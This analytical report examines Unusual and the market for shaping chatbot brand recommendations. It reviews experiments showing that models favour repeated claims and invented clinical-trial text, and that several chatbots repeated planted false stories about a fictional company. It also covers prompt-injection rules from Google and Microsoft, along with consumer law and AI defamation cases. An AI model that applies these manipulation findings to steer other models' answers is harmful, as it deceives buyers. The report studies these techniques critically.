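Without a controlled test, the case for Unusual's method depends partly on the company's theory that models respond to marketing much as people do. In a job advertisement on Y Combinator, the company describes its work as "applied psychology" on language models. In the funding announcement in MarTech Series, its investor Kulveer Taggar compares models to "key opinion leaders", a marketing term for experts whose views others follow.

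Maloney explained the theory most fully on *On Top of PR*. Search engines follow an algorithm, which companies learned to exploit. Maloney argued that models behave more like "fallible, biased humans" and that a company can persuade them with clear claims, real proof, a consistent message and corroboration from trusted sources.

Jack's advice to write informatively and give competitors some credit fits this theory, as does Maloney's remark that chatbots ignore marketing language. According to AdExchanger, this credit is meant to highlight a company's own strengths by comparison.

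Models learn from human writing, so they could well have picked up human habits of judgment. People respond to famous names, repetition and flattering wording as well as to good evidence. If models do too, the company with the best evidence won't necessarily be the one that persuades them.

### What models find convincing

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected web paragraphs on both sides of disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one paragraph from each side and recorded which side its answer took. Then they edited the paragraphs and repeated the test.

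Edits that added scientific references or other information, or made the tone more objective, generally didn't make a paragraph more likely to win, and sometimes made it less likely. Edits that tied the paragraph more closely to the question helped a lot. Even adding an opening sentence that said the text was about that question improved the results.

This counts against Jack's advice about tone, but developers have long since replaced the five models in the study. Wan and colleagues also left out web addresses and publication dates, so they did not test whether a trusted publisher makes a claim more convincing.

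Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) did test this in *Whose Facts Win?*, using 13 models with publicly available weights. They showed each model two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as where an invented organization had its headquarters, and attributed each table to an invented source. Most of the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations. This supports Maloney's emphasis on trusted sources.

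Repeating a social media user's table could reverse the models' preference for the government's version, but attributing it to more people made little difference. When the same user's table appeared twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government's. When a table appeared once under two users' names, the models generally still favoured the government's.

If commercial chatbots behave the same way, one press release copied across several websites could count for as much as several independent reviews. That would fit Seer Interactive's suspicion that models treated copies of one client's complaint as agreement among several people. People, too, tend to find a statement more accurate after hearing it twice. But Schuster and colleagues had the models pick an answer without reasoning first, and none was among the most capable available.

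Both studies also give a reason to be careful with surveys like Unusual's. When Wan and colleagues asked models to rate how convincing a paragraph was, the ratings had little relation to which paragraphs won. Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which of two kinds of source was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model's answer was the opposite of the preference it had shown when choosing between tables. So a model may rate a product highly for enterprise readiness and still not recommend it to a large enterprise.

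### What a sentence is worth

Shopping experiments are closer to what Unusual's customers care about. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues repeated an experiment that other researchers had run on people. They sent 3,600 AI agents, built on six recent models, to a mock online grocery store to choose between two products in each of six categories.

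Without a label, the agents chose a given product about half the time. When it carried a label for the highest customer satisfaction in its category, they chose it about 96 percent of the time. The rate was 98 percent with the models' reasoning set to high, so extra reasoning did not protect them from the label's influence. Following the label may have been reasonable, because customer satisfaction is useful information when little else separates two cartons of milk.

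*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measured such influence in money. The researchers showed a model two closely matched pairs of headphones, added a sentence to one description, and raised that pair's price until the model chose it only half the time. For GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, a claim that the headphones were the best-selling, with over 10,000 customers, was worth 12.9 percent of the price, or about $17 on a $130 pair. "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 19.8 percent, "Only a few left in stock" 1.6 percent, and "A popular choice" 0.7 percent.

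Some of GPT-4o's choices were sensible. It would accept a price only 1.9 percent higher for a coffee machine recommended by audio experts, but 21.6 percent higher when the experts were in the right field. Other choices had nothing to do with evidence. GPT-4o would accept a price 22.3 percent higher for headphones described as kept by "9 out of 10 buyers" than for headphones described as returned by 1 in 10, although the two descriptions mean the same thing.

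People are also prone to this framing effect, but Meta's Llama 3.3 showed no sign of it. Scarcity claims, a standard way to hurry human shoppers, were worth at most 2 percent on any model that responded meaningfully to the task. At equal prices, Claude Sonnet chose the product with the scarcity claim only 19 percent of the time. Models therefore resemble people in some ways, which vary by model.

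### A known name against unknown ones

Many of Unusual's potential customers compete with better-known companies. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) tested how much a known name is worth. They used skincare products because shoppers can't easily judge their quality before buying.

Researchers made lists of ten products, one from an established brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. All ten had the same price, active ingredients, 4.5-star rating and 5,000 reviews. The researchers then asked GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, in English and Chinese, to recommend one product to a 25-year-old programmer with oily skin. The models chose the established brand in all 670 valid trials, compared with about 67 expected by chance.

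The known brand's advantage disappeared when the unknown brand had clearly better specifications. In those head-to-head trials, the models chose the known brand only 3 percent of the time.

Chu and Hou then varied one feature at a time. When the two products' ratings were equal, the unknown brand won 6.0 percent of trials. When its rating was 0.1 stars higher, it won 64.3 percent. They drew a straight line between these results to estimate the advantage it would need to win half the time:

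0.1 × (50 − 6.0) ÷ (64.3 − 6.0) ≈ 0.075 stars

By the same method, a discount of 7.3 percent or 1.6 times as many reviews would also be enough.

The models varied widely around these averages. With the 0.1-star advantage, the unknown brand won 92 percent of trials on GPT-4o mini, 83 percent on Gemini and 22 percent on Claude. On Claude, its win rate levelled off at 42.5 percent however much its rating improved.

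Chu and Hou describe the brand name as a tiebreaker. In their ranking experiment, product features explained 82.4 percent of the variation and brand identity 1.2 percent. Those percentages depend on how much the researchers varied the features, and would differ in a market of similar products. Among medium-quality products, the known brand's average rank was 1.50 and the unknown brands' was 5.62.

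Known brands also did well outside skincare. Anker's USB-C cables and Duracell's batteries won every valid trial against invented rivals with identical specifications. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that models' preferences for particular sources sometimes completely override the content, and that simple instructions often fail to correct this.

### Claims that look like evidence

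In their next experiment, Chu and Hou kept the specifications identical and added marketing text to the unknown brand's description. Without such text, the brand won about 4 percent of the time. The table shows how often it won with each kind of text.

| Text added to the unknown brand | Claude | GPT-4o mini | Gemini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert backing and a clinical trial | 55% | 69% | 99% | 73.3% |
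| Popularity with customers | 7% | 69% | 81% | 50.7% |
| Comparison with more expensive products | 0% | 34% | 3% | 12.9% |
| Limited supply | 0% | 32% | 1% | 11.6% |
| Harm from going without it | 0% | 25% | 2% | 9.6% |

The most successful text said that dermatologists had helped develop the product and that a peer-reviewed trial of 120 people had confirmed that it worked. On average, this text helped as much as an extra 0.17 stars or a 15.3 percent discount.

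This supports Jack's advice to write more like a scientist than a salesperson. Detail mattered too, since a vaguer claim, "Formulated with dermatologist input", won only 12 to 15 percent of trials on each model.

But Chu and Hou had made up the trial to test how persuasive such language could be. Unusual tells job applicants that marketing claims without substance no longer work, yet this invented claim was the most effective text in the experiment. A real company that invented a trial would risk legal action.

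The models had no way to look up the trial. With web search, a model might find no record of it and discount the claim, as in Maloney's example of the patent law firm. Unusual's theory would be stronger if models routinely made such checks, but this experiment can't show whether they do.

Chu and Hou also tried a more boastful version that cited a Stanford partnership, an industry award and a 97 percent recommendation rate among dermatologists. It won 92.5 percent of trials on GPT-4o mini and 100 percent on Gemini, but only 8.8 percent on Claude. Maloney's description of chatbots that ignore marketing language fits Claude in this experiment, but not the other two. Combining the clinical claim with customer praise raised the success rate on GPT-4o mini to 91.2 percent but lowered it on Claude to 21.2 percent.

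This is a problem for a company that publishes one set of pages for every chatbot. The restrained version of the clinical claim was the only text in the table to win more than half the trials on all three models, so Jack's preference for a moderate tone may be a good compromise. But the evidence for Claude is weak, because the plausible range for the text's win rate is 24 to 85 percent.

None of these experiments tested Jack's other suggestion, to give competitors credit. Doing so could help because a page comparing two products closely matches a buyer's question about both, but it also gives the model the competitor's name and strengths.

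### When competitors do the same

In their last experiment, Chu and Hou again used lists of ten products. They added the restrained clinical claim to the descriptions of one, three, six or all nine unknown brands and left the known brand's description neutral.

| Unknown brands making the claim | Known brand's share of recommendations | Average share for each brand making the claim |
|---|---|---|
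| 0 | 100% | – |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 15.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 4.1% |
| 9 | 93.8% | 0.7% |

A single rival took most of the known brand's recommendations. As more rivals made the same claim, it no longer set any of them apart, and the models went back to recommending the known brand. The recovery was nearly complete on Claude, at 99.4 percent, and weakest on Gemini, at 84.9 percent.

In the last row, the models usually chose the one product that didn't claim a successful trial over the nine that did. A shopper who believed the claims would probably have chosen one of the nine, so the models don't seem to have been weighing evidence.

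Chu and Hou compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if all had held back. Once any rival had made the claim, an unknown brand that did not make it received no recommendations in any of 1,414 trials. A brand that made the claim got some recommendations, even if it was the last of the nine to do so. But as the number of brands making the claim rose from one to nine, their combined share fell from 80.2 to 6.2 percent.

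The nine unknown brands were in something more like a crowded market than a strict prisoner's dilemma. When none of them made the claim, they all got nothing, so 0.7 percent each was a slight improvement. They would lose out only if the work cost more than the extra recommendations were worth, and then some of them would stop paying for it, just as new companies stop entering a crowded market when the next one can't cover its costs.

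Brands face a prisoner's dilemma only if they have something to lose. Suppose two equally famous brands each get 50 percent of recommendations. If only one optimizes, it gets 80 percent and the other gets 20. If both do, each still gets 50 percent but has also paid for the work. Each would still optimize, because doing so gets it 80 percent instead of 50 if the other brand doesn't optimize, and 50 instead of 20 if the other does.

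The 80–20 split in this example comes from the experiment, which did not test how a known brand would respond. A brand whose share had fallen to 19.8 percent would probably respond quickly.

Other studies show that competitors affect each other. Martinez notes that in the original GEO study, adding references raised the visibility of the fifth-ranked source by 115.1 percent and lowered that of the first-ranked source by 30.3 percent. Puerto and colleagues found that a method's gains shrink as more competitors adopt it. Buecheler and colleagues describe earlier research in which sellers planted manipulative text to promote their own products and discredit others. As more sellers did this, recommendation rates fell for all products, which is much closer to a true dilemma.

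### Why real brands might fare differently

Chu and Hou invented their brands and screened the names to make sure the models knew nothing about them. A real startup usually has some reviews, news coverage or customers, so their result of zero recommendations is probably too pessimistic for one. Monaco and colleagues, who used real product pages, found a much smaller advantage for real names.

The models also received all ten products in the prompt, whereas a chatbot that searches the web has to find them first. Chu and Hou added a simple search step that selected the products whose descriptions best matched the question. When it selected only five of the ten and no rival made the clinical claim, the known brand was never among the five, so the models never recommended it. When it selected all ten, the results were much the same as without it.

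Famous brands can still appear in real searches, because commercial search engines use much more than one short description and a famous brand has many pages they can find. The more useful finding for Unusual is that the clinical claim barely changed how well a description matched the question, so text that persuades a model may do little to help a page reach the model through search.

The biggest difference from a real market is that the products were identical and the buyer was always the same. One brand could gain only at another's expense, and no recommendation could be better than another. In a real market, a large law firm with strict security rules may need different software from a lawyer working alone. If every supplier published accurate details, each buyer could get a better recommendation, and several suppliers could gain customers whose needs they meet.

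Competitors would also find it harder to cancel out each other's claims. A rival can quickly copy the tone and layout of Reducto's pages, but it can't truthfully claim Reducto's clients, which include some of the largest American companies.

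## When does shaping an AI's answer become deception, and what rules apply?

Suppose a legal software company encrypts each law firm's files with a separate key, but AI models never mention this because the company has never described it publicly. The company then publishes a page explaining the feature, with a link to an auditor's report. Now suppose a skincare company publishes a page about a clinical trial that never took place, like the one Chu and Hou made up for their experiment. Either page could make an AI's answer more favourable to the company that published it.

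Martinez proposes four tests for telling acceptable optimization from manipulation, and a text has to pass all of them:

- The facts and their qualifications are still true after the rewrite.
- The statistics, reviews and references are real, and others can check them.
- The text informs the user and contains no hidden commands to the model.
- The company discloses its commercial interest and doesn't invent faults in its competitors.

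The encryption page passes if it is complete, which includes saying so if only customers on the most expensive plan get separate keys. The page about the trial fails on facts and on evidence. It passes the other two tests because it contains no hidden command and anyone who opens it can see which company published it. So a company can be open about its commercial interest and still deceive people.

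A page with hidden commands is deceptive even if the rest of it is accurate. Researchers have used planted text to manipulate the recommendations of commercial AI services.

### True, one-sided and written for machines

A page meant only for machines is harder to judge when every sentence on it is true. It might list a software company's largest clients and security certificates but leave out that small customers wait days for support. With no forged references, hidden commands or slurs on competitors, the page would probably pass Martinez's tests as long as the company's name was on it.

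Ordinary advertising is just as one-sided, but its readers know who wrote it and allow for that. If a model condenses the page into two sentences of a neutral-sounding comparison, the buyer may not know that the information came from the company. Journalists, competitors and customers are also less likely to notice the omission, because they seldom read pages written for machines.

Unusual's pages come close to this case because Jack intends them for search engines rather than people, though people can open them. His advice to write almost like a research paper makes their commercial purpose less obvious, while his advice to give competitors some credit makes them fairer. It would also be useful to ask whether the company would hand the same page to a buyer at a sales meeting. The page could still be one-sided, but the buyer would know whose it was and could ask what it left out.

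### False stories about an invented company

Models also have to choose between a company's pages and what others write about it. Makosiewicz (2025), in *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, tested how well they do this. Makosiewicz works for Ahrefs, which sells software for SEO and monitoring AI answers.

Makosiewicz invented a luxury paperweight company called Xarumei, built a website for it, and asked eight AI products 56 questions about it. The questions contained false assumptions, such as that a celebrity had endorsed the paperweights.

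Makosiewicz then added an official FAQ page to the website, with denials such as "We have never been acquired". At the same time, three false accounts of the company appeared elsewhere: a blog post, a Reddit discussion, and an article on the publishing site Medium that looked like a journalist's investigation. They contradicted the FAQ and one another. Makosiewicz asked the 56 questions again and published the results on 10 December 2025.

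| AI product | Before the false accounts | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-5 Thinking | Right on 53 or 54 of 56 questions | Cited the FAQ in 84% of answers and repeated false claims in under 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Answered that the company did not exist | Answered the same, and never used the FAQ |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Google's AI Mode | Often doubted that the company existed | Repeated the Medium and Reddit stories |
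| Perplexity | Wrong on about 40% of questions | Repeated false founders, cities and production figures |
| Grok 4 | Mixed correct answers with inventions | Repeated the same kinds of false detail |
| Microsoft Copilot | Went along with leading questions | Blended all three false accounts |

Gemini and Perplexity repeated planted claims in 37 to 39 percent of their answers. With 56 questions, the margin of error for each figure is about 13 points either way, so chance doesn't explain the gap between them and ChatGPT.

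Makosiewicz concludes that AI models are more likely to use detailed false claims than vague true ones. The FAQ stated that Xarumei did not publish its sales, while the false accounts gave exact numbers, and several models used the numbers. This supports Unusual's idea of filling knowledge gaps. But Makosiewicz published the FAQ and the false accounts together, so the experiment can't show how much the FAQ helped.

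The scoring is also odd because Xarumei did not exist. ChatGPT cited the FAQ when it told one questioner that the company had never faced a lawsuit. Makosiewicz counted that as resisting manipulation, but the FAQ also described a fictional company, and only Claude's answer was strictly correct. A real company that had been sued could publish the same denial, and a model that always trusted official pages would repeat it.

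AI companies have since released newer models, which may do better, but the problem remained the following spring. Ticong (2026) reports in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* that a BBC investigation found misleading pages could influence Google's AI Overviews and other major chatbots.

### What the search and AI companies forbid

On 15 May 2026 Google changed the definition of spam at the top of its policies. According to Search Engine Land's comparison, the old definition covered techniques that deceive users or manipulate Google "into ranking content highly", and the new one adds attempts "to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google called the change a clarification. It applies existing rules to AI answers and creates no new ones, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026).

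Google can rank a site lower or remove it from search results for breaking its rule against manipulation. This is the clearest rule about text aimed at a model, but it doesn't define "manipulate" precisely. Trying to appear in AI answers can't count as manipulation by itself, because Google publishes a guide to doing it. Much depends on a page's purpose, which outsiders can only infer.

Several of Google's specific rules bear on work like Unusual's:

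- A site may not use cloaking, the practice of showing people and search engines different pages, which Jack already rules out.
- A site may not publish many pages mainly to manipulate rankings rather than help users. In its guide, Google applies this to separate pages for every way someone might phrase a question, if their main purpose is to influence AI answers.
- A business may not attract users with intentionally false information about itself or its services. The invented trial would break this rule.
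- Nobody may send automated queries to Google Search without permission, including to check rankings.

The rule about many pages is the most awkward for Unusual. Chen and Koudas found that pages closely matching people's questions got more citations, which is a reason to write one page per question. Separate pages on encryption and access controls should be safe because they answer different questions, but ten pages that answer the same question in different words would be hard to defend.

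The rule on automated queries could affect how firms measure AI answers as well as how they change them. A firm that tracks AI Overviews by running thousands of automated searches would need Google's permission. The rule concerns Google Search, so it would not apply to questions sent to Gemini through Google's paid API for developers.

Google also tells site owners that they don't need to write differently for AI. In June 2026 it added that its search engine ignores llms.txt files, the proposed website summaries for language models, so they neither help nor harm a site's ranking, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026). Although the address of Unusual's own reference manual begins with "llms", the company's manuals are ordinary web pages, so Google can index them and its spam rules apply to them.

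Microsoft has a narrower rule about text written to give commands to a model, known as prompt injection. Search Engine Land's *Prompt injection added to Bing Webmaster Guidelines* quotes the original 2024 version, which allowed Bing to demote a site or remove it from its results. Search Engine Journal reports that in 2026 Microsoft expanded this brief warning into a full section, "Prompt Injection and AI Manipulation". It covers attempts to interfere with the models behind Bing and Copilot. A factual page with no commands in it is very different from what Microsoft describes.

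According to OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers*, any public website can appear in ChatGPT's search results.

Each company can enforce its rules only on its own service. Chen and Koudas found little overlap between the pages ChatGPT retrieved and Google's top results, so ChatGPT could still use a page that Google demotes for spam.

### What consumer law covers

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. Advertisers also need evidence for factual claims before they make them. The skincare company would break these rules by publishing its invented trial on any public web page, even if no AI model read the page.

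Under the FTC's endorsement guides, people who recommend a product should disclose any payment, job or other connection that could affect their opinion. A separate FTC rule, in force since October 2024, bans fake reviews and lets the agency seek fines for them. Both matter most for earned media. Employees who pose as satisfied customers on Reddit risk breaking the law even if they only want to influence ChatGPT, because people read Reddit too. Jack's advice against self-praise on Reddit is therefore legally sensible as well as tactful.

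The law is less clear on text that only a model reads. The buyer sees only the model's answer, which may repeat the company's claim, garble it or leave it out. A regulator would probably argue that the company had misled the buyer through the model. That argument looks sound but appears to be untested. The regulator would also have to show that the text caused the misleading answer. Because answers vary between runs, that would require repeated tests with and without the text.

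In the closest American case, described in *Court allows TM and false advertising claims* (2026), two companies, Montway and SGT, accused Nexus of "toxic backlinking". They claimed that Nexus had created links associating them with untrustworthy websites and unsavoury goods, and that fewer customers reached their sites as a result. The court allowed the false advertising claims to proceed and agreed that the links were comparable to negative advertising. The commentary casts doubt on that comparison, and the court has not found that Nexus did what its rivals allege. Still, the decision suggests that a company can't escape a false advertising claim simply because its conduct targeted a search engine.

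In the European Union, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading claims to consumers and misleading omissions, which leave out information an average consumer needs to make a decision. The ban on omissions makes the directive more relevant to pages that are true but one-sided than a simple ban on false statements would be. Whether the directive covers pages that consumers encounter only through an AI model's summary is also untested.

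The directive also requires search services to disclose when a company has paid for a higher ranking. Unusual's customers pay Unusual, and no money goes to OpenAI or Google, so this requirement probably doesn't apply. The directive doesn't protect business buyers, who are the main customers of Reducto and Parley. These buyers have to rely on national law and a narrower EU directive on misleading advertising.

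### When the AI is wrong

A company that finds a false statement about itself in an AI answer can report it to the provider. Most chatbots let users flag an answer, as Makosiewicz notes. The company can also publish a correction, as Seer Interactive did, or sue.

Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, tried Google's correction tools before it sued, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025). Customers had begun cancelling contracts in late 2024 after they read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. There had been no such lawsuit. The tools did not help, and Wolf River sued Google for defamation on 11 March 2025. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the case is one of at least six AI defamation suits filed in the United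 States within two years.

Wolf River has evidence of a particular deal lost because of an AI answer, and Unusual has published no such evidence for Reducto. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes the complaint, which describes a customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract on 5 March 2025, citing Google's statements. Wolf River puts its losses for 2024 alone at $24.7 million, equal to about 165 contracts of that size, and will have to show that Google's answers caused those losses.

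No court has yet decided that question. Google had 30 days to ask to move the case to federal court after learning that more than $75,000 was at stake. A letter served with the complaint in March 2025 gave a figure of $24.7 million, but Google did not ask until June. On 9 January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan therefore sent the case back to Minnesota state court, ruling only on where the case belongs.

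Another American case has gone a little further. Robert Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, sued Google over AI answers that falsely said, among other things, that Starbuck had been accused of sexual assault. On 24 July 2026 the Delaware judge, Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, refused to dismiss the suit. Adams did not decide whether an AI's output can be defamatory, because Google had accepted, for the purposes of its motion, that it can. Delaware also sets a low bar at this stage, since a claim needs only to be conceivable and the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true.

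Starbuck's evidence of how far the statements spread includes an answer generated by Google's AI, according to which it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that the number was unreliable because the complaint was about its AI making things up. That objection is fair, and it applies to anyone who treats a chatbot's account of its own behaviour as data.

To win such a suit under American law, a public figure must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Private companies usually face a lower standard. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, Wolf River's case is considerably stronger than earlier ones because the company appears not to be a public figure and has evidence of financial loss. Reporting an error is worthwhile even if the provider ignores the report, because it creates a dated record that the provider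 knew about the error.

German courts have moved faster. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes a Munich ruling of 28 May 2026 over an AI Overview that falsely linked a publisher to subscription scams. Google had not corrected the error after receiving a formal demand, according to ASIS International (2026).

German courts normally hold a search engine liable for other people's pages only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. The Munich court held Google directly liable because the AI Overview had composed new statements that appeared on none of the cited pages. It rejected the defence that users could check the sources, and it did not limit its order to Germany. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* adds the practical reason that the victims couldn't sue the cited websites, which had not made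 the false statements, and couldn't effectively sue Google without direct liability.

The order is an interim injunction, and Google has pushed back against it (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). A court in Hamm has based a similar duty on unfair competition law. That case can be appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, whose decision would carry much more weight.

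These disputes are a skewed sample of how well the correction channels work, because a company whose complaint succeeds has no reason to sue. Google does fix some errors. The musician Ashley MacIsaac sued after an AI Overview wrongly mentioned criminal offences and, according to the suit, cost MacIsaac a concert. Search Engine Journal reports that the false summary no longer appears.

Defamation law would do little for most of Unusual's customers anyway. It covers false statements of fact, such as a claim about a lawsuit that never happened. The models' judgments about Reducto and Seer were closer to opinions, and a company that a model leaves out of its recommendations has no false statement to sue over. For these problems, publishing better information may be the only remedy.

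### Influence the reader can't see

Firms in this business also defend it this way. Makosiewicz argues that AI will talk about a brand whatever the brand does, and that without a clear official version it will use a convincing Reddit post or make something up. If Reducto really does serve some of America's largest companies, it is paying to correct an error, and buyers also benefit when a model can find this information.

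Critics object to the lack of disclosure. Martinez warns that sponsored or optimized content can influence an answer without the disclosure that conventional advertising requires. A buyer who asks ChatGPT for document software can recognize a labelled advertisement beside the answer, but has no way to know that a supplier paid for the page one of the answer's sentences is based on.

Public relations has always worked partly this way, since newspapers print stories that began as press releases. A good reporter checks the release and attributes its claims to the company, but a model may do neither. Citations help, because a link to Reducto's website shows where a claim came from. But Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT often names brands that appear on none of the pages it cites.

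The critics are right that disclosure is missing, but Unusual can't fix that alone. Even if it labeled each page as commissioned marketing, a model could drop the label when summarizing the page. AI companies are better placed to help because they could have their models write "according to the company" before a supplier's claims about itself, as a careful reporter would. Martinez recommends disclosing commercial relationships that may affect a recommendation and letting publishers inspect and challenge incorrect attributions.

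Filtering out promotional text would be cruder than attributing it. Martinez points out that a strict filter could penalize small companies that describe their products honestly, while a loose one favours whoever can publish the most. Attribution avoids that choice by keeping the claim in the answer and letting the buyer decide how far to trust it. If higher courts follow the Munich court and treat AI answers as the provider's own words, Google and its rivals will have a stronger reason to make clear which claims are someone else's.

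## Is there a lasting business in this?

Unusual can last only if buyers keep taking advice from AI and companies keep paying an outside firm to influence that advice. The best-known statistic in its funding coverage is a poor guide to this demand.

SiliconANGLE credited a McKinsey survey with the claim that half of Google searches already have AI summaries. The claim comes from *New front door to the internet*, an October 2025 article by the consulting firm, which attributes both that figure and its forecast of 75 percent by 2028 to "trend analysis" without explaining what it analysed. McKinsey did run a survey, in which half of consumers said they deliberately use AI search, so the two findings probably got mixed up.

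Studies differ widely on how often searches produce AI summaries. The Pew Research Center tracked almost 70,000 Google searches by 900 American adults, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. Of the searches made in March 2025, 18 percent produced an AI summary, Fortune (2025) reported. Martinez cites two later studies. Xu and colleagues found summaries on 13.7 percent of 55,393 trending queries, and Grossman and colleagues found them on 51.5 percent of a sample meant to be representative.

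These rates can all be right, because Google shows summaries far more often for some kinds of search. In the Xu study, the rate rose to 64.7 percent for queries phrased as questions. If Google showed a summary for 65 percent of questions and 10 percent of other searches, a sample with 7 percent questions would have a rate of about 14 percent, and one with 75 percent questions would have a rate of about 51 percent. The studies also covered different dates and subjects, and Pew counted every search its volunteers made, including routine ones.

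The rate for questions matters most to Unusual. Someone choosing document software is likely to phrase their search as a question, so McKinsey's 50 percent may even be too low for the searches Unusual's customers care about.

### How much buying passes through AI

Pew found that people clicked an ordinary result in 8 percent of searches with a summary and nearly twice as often in searches without one. The consulting firm Bain estimates that visits from search have fallen by 15 to 25 percent because people read answers without clicking. Maloney quoted the same range on the podcast, probably from Bain.

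Publishers, who need visits to sell advertising, have suffered the worst losses. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55 percent between April 2022 and April 2025, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. Google launched its AI summaries only in 2024, so they can't explain the whole decline. A software company is in a different position because it can still win a customer who read about it in an AI answer and never visited its blog.

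Website visits from AI services have grown from a low base. According to Microsoft figures reported by TechRound, AI services sent 1.13 billion visits to leading websites in June 2025, up 357 percent in a year. That implies about 250 million visits in June 2024. These figures don't show how many visitors bought anything.

McKinsey also expects $750 billion of American revenue to "funnel through" AI search by 2028. Most of that would presumably come from purchases that people would have made even without a chatbot. It is also mainly consumer spending, while Reducto and Parley sell to businesses.

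Unusual's newer slogan, "Market to AI agents", depends on software doing the buying. McKinsey forecasts this too, but gives no figure for what agents already buy. Agents seem more likely to start with groceries than with business software, which often requires a security review and a signed contract. An agent could still draw up the shortlist, as chatbots already do, so Unusual's service would be useful even if agents never buy anything.

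### The "first and only" company

Unusual's claim to be the "first and only" company of its kind is hard to defend, because other companies already sold parts of the service. Evertune, a New York startup founded in 2024, measures how AI models describe, rank and recommend a brand. It sends more than 100,000 prompts to 11 AI systems for each report, according to *Evertune AI Brand Index* (2026), a profile on the public relations trade site Everything-PR. Evertune raised its first $4 million in October 2024, eleven months before Unusual's present service went on sale. Jellyfish's Share of Model also covers the strengths and weaknesses that models attribute to a brand.

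Other firms combine measurement with writing. The Prompting Company tests which questions bring up a customer's product and hosts pages written for AI agents. Everything-PR's *The Prompting Company* (2026) dates its first funding round to October 2025. Yolando, in Toronto, shows marketers how models describe their brand and then generates content to improve those descriptions, according to Everything-PR's *Yolando* (2026). The company launched on 26 January 2026, three weeks after Unusual's announcement.

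Even SiliconANGLE's report on Unusual's funding mentions "multiple startups" that help with AI brand alignment, and adds that many of them imitate SEO. Unusual might still have been the first to combine opinion surveys, reasoning traces and commissioned pages in one service, but a rival could copy that combination without inventing anything.

The difference in marketing language is also disappearing. Peec AI, a Berlin company that started with visibility tracking, now offers to improve how often AI services find a brand and how they represent and recommend it.

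### Rivals with far more money

Profound has raised the most. On 15 September 2026 it announced a $180 million round led by Sequoia Capital and Kleiner Perkins that valued it at $1.8 billion (Stanciuc, *Profound raised $180m at a $1.8bn valuation to sell brands visibility*, 2026). That was nearly double its valuation in February, when it raised $96 million. At the low end, ChatFeatured, a team of five in Toronto, raised $2 million (BetaKit, *ChatFeatured secures $2 million USD to optimize your company’s chatbot reach*, 2026).

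| Company | Latest funding announced or reported | Total raised | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatFeatured | $2 million, July 2026 | Not stated | BetaKit |
| Unusual | $3.6 million, January 2026 | $3.6 million | SiliconANGLE |
| The Prompting Company | $6.5 million, October 2025 | $6.5 million | Everything-PR |
| Yolando | Total announced January 2026 | $8.5 million | Everything-PR |
| Evertune | $15 million, August 2025 | $19 million | Everything-PR |
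| Profound | $180 million, September 2026 | Over $335 million | Stanciuc |

Profound has raised about 93 times as much as Unusual. Y Combinator has invested in both Unusual and The Prompting Company, so its backing doesn't show that it expects Unusual to beat the competition.

Investors have funded firms with different customers. Pie raised $19.5 million to help small businesses get found in AI search (Dina, 2026, *Pie raises $19.5M to keep small firms visible in AI search*). AirOps, which helps companies produce content for AI search, raised $40 million in November 2025 (Everything-PR, 2026, *AirOps*).

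Peec AI provides better evidence of demand because it has published its revenue. *Peec AI doubles revenue in six months to hit $20M ARR* (IT Business Net, 2026), a company press release, reports $20 million in annual recurring revenue, up from $10 million in May. This figure scales what subscribers pay now to a full year, so it doesn't show how many will renew. Peec has more than 4,000 customers, who pay an average of about $5,000 a year.

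Its plans start at $95 a month, according to Everything-PR's *Profound vs Peec AI* (2026). Unusual's only known price, $3,499 a month, is about 37 times that. Unusual does more, including writing the pages, but a customer has to believe the extra work has an effect.

Some of these companies will probably buy one another. In November 2026 Ranketta, a Czech startup that tracks whether shops' products appear in AI recommendations, raised €1 million and bought its competitor Phemly, according to The Recursive's *Czech AI Startup Ranketta Raises €1M, Acquires Phemly* (2026). Larger software companies want these tools too. Adobe announced in November 2025 that it would buy Semrush, which sells SEO and AI tracking software, for about $1.9 billion. A similar purchase of Unusual could reward its investors, but the Semrush deal also gives Adobe a competing product to sell to its existing customers.

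### What the AI companies could change

Unusual depends on services that other companies control. If OpenAI makes ChatGPT search the web less often, as it appears to have done in the months before February 2026, fewer answers will draw on the pages Unusual writes. Google can also rewrite its spam rules again. Every firm in the table faces this risk, but a large one can afford to rebuild its product after a change.

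AI developers can also decide how much of a reasoning trace to show. If they hid the traces, Unusual would lose a source of clues, though an unreliable one. It could still test how changing the text a model reads affects its answers.

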